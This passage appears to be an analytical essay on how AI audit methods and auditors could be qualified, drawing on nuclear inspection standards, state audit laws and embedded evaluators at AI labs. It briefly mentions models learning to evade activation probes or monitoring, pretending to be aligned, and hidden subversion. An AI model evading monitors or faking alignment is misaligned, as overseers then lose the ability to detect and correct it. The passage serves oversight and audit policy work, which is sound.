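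Running the probe during real use avoids most of the difficulty, and OpenAI's activation classifiers already run during training and some internal use. But real use creates other difficulties. An auditor may not know which answers are slanted, so a missed bias leaves no record, like a missed crack. The model can also adapt over time. If developers train it to get low scores on a probe, it may learn to behave in the same way without setting the probe off. For a similar reason, OpenAI says automated graders should not see its models' written reasoning during training, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The draft justification should therefore include one more essential parameter, that nobody has used the probe or its scores to train the model.

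This objection weakens any qualification that relies only on staged tests. It is less serious for methods that read activations during real use or don't run the model, so a qualification body could reasonably ask developers to include at least one such method in any important audit.

### Who would judge the method

A qualification body for AI audits would need its own secret stock of models with planted flaws, people who can make new ones, and no financial interest in the result. It shouldn't have developed the method. A public institute such as the UK AI Security Institute seems the best candidate, since it doesn't sell audits and its researchers have already built models intended to defeat auditors. Alternatives include a non-profit evaluator and, as ENIQ allows, an expert panel set up for a single qualification. Developers could share the cost of the models, as American nuclear plants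 share test pieces.

The outside evaluators that AI companies have started to admit are the closest to this role. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised "embedded" evaluators with access like an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, started work at Anthropic in October. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can redact narrow categories of information. It expects its evaluators to understand how an evaluation can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to be aligned. This is a sensible requirement for people who might judge methods, but their main task is to assess the company's models, incidents and practices.

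OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, and several of them do concern methods:

- Transluce, a research lab, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and has preliminarily agreed to a broader assessment of it.
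- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will assess, among other things, whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Transluce's assignment comes closest to qualification because Transluce assesses a set of tests. But the assignment lasts only six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The published terms also include no target detection rate and no certificate. An assessment of "coverage" could find that the tests omit a type of flaw without measuring how often they miss the flaws they are meant to find. Adding a blind trial on planted flaws would bring the assignment much closer to what ENIQ requires.

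The arrangements also fall short of ENIQ's standard of independence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and must approve what Transluce sees. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, is Accenture's AI business, and that Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that both developers had sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports, and Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions. Nuclear vendors can keep trade secrets too, but ENIQ requires that the qualification body be able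 to obtain every reference a justification cites.

### Who would certify the auditors

Most of the new rules concern auditors and developers. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, the policies and processes companies use to govern their AI. It covers the competence of the certifying organisation and its staff, but not whether a probe or an auditing agent can find a hidden objective.

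In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on AI audits. According to CIO Dive, Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, while Senate Bill 813 establishes how outside organisations can check AI systems for compliance with state law. CalMatters adds that AB 1405 would allow a state agency to investigate violations, which could lead to an auditor's removal from the registry. An early version of AB 1405, described in a California Legislature analysis, required auditors to document the basis of their results and keep the documents for at least ten years. If this requirement survived, the documents would help people investigate why an audit had missed a flaw. But registration doesn't involve a practical examination on models with planted flaws, so it tests skill less well than NAS 410, which requires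 inspectors to find flaws in samples.

Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, under Senate Bill 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the auditor examines the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law, and must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also requires screening for conflicts of interest. A developer could apparently pass by following its published safety framework, even if the tests in that framework were poor at finding hidden behaviour.

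The Illinois law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which will be difficult while so few exist for AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI is integrated into larger systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents didn't specify an explicit role for the auditor, and over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, so auditors have few thoroughly tested approaches to choose from.

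*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit deserves, ranging from a system audit over a limited time to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes Level 1 as roughly the current practice of limited outside testing with restricted access, and Level 4 as strong enough for an international treaty. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

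These levels resemble ENIQ's qualification levels, but they mostly describe how deeply and for how long an auditor examines a company, whereas ENIQ's levels determine how much evidence the qualification body needs that an inspection works. More access should improve an audit, as the three successful teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game suggest, but an auditor with full access and an unreliable probe could still miss the bias in the example. The two approaches could be combined if each higher assurance level required both more access and stronger evidence for the methods used.

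A later proposal from OpenAI could create a direct need for such evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's leaders want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a capability limit. For the first limit, the leaders suggest criteria based on how well people can monitor the models. A developer could hardly meet these criteria without showing how often its monitoring misses the behaviour it is supposed to catch. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.
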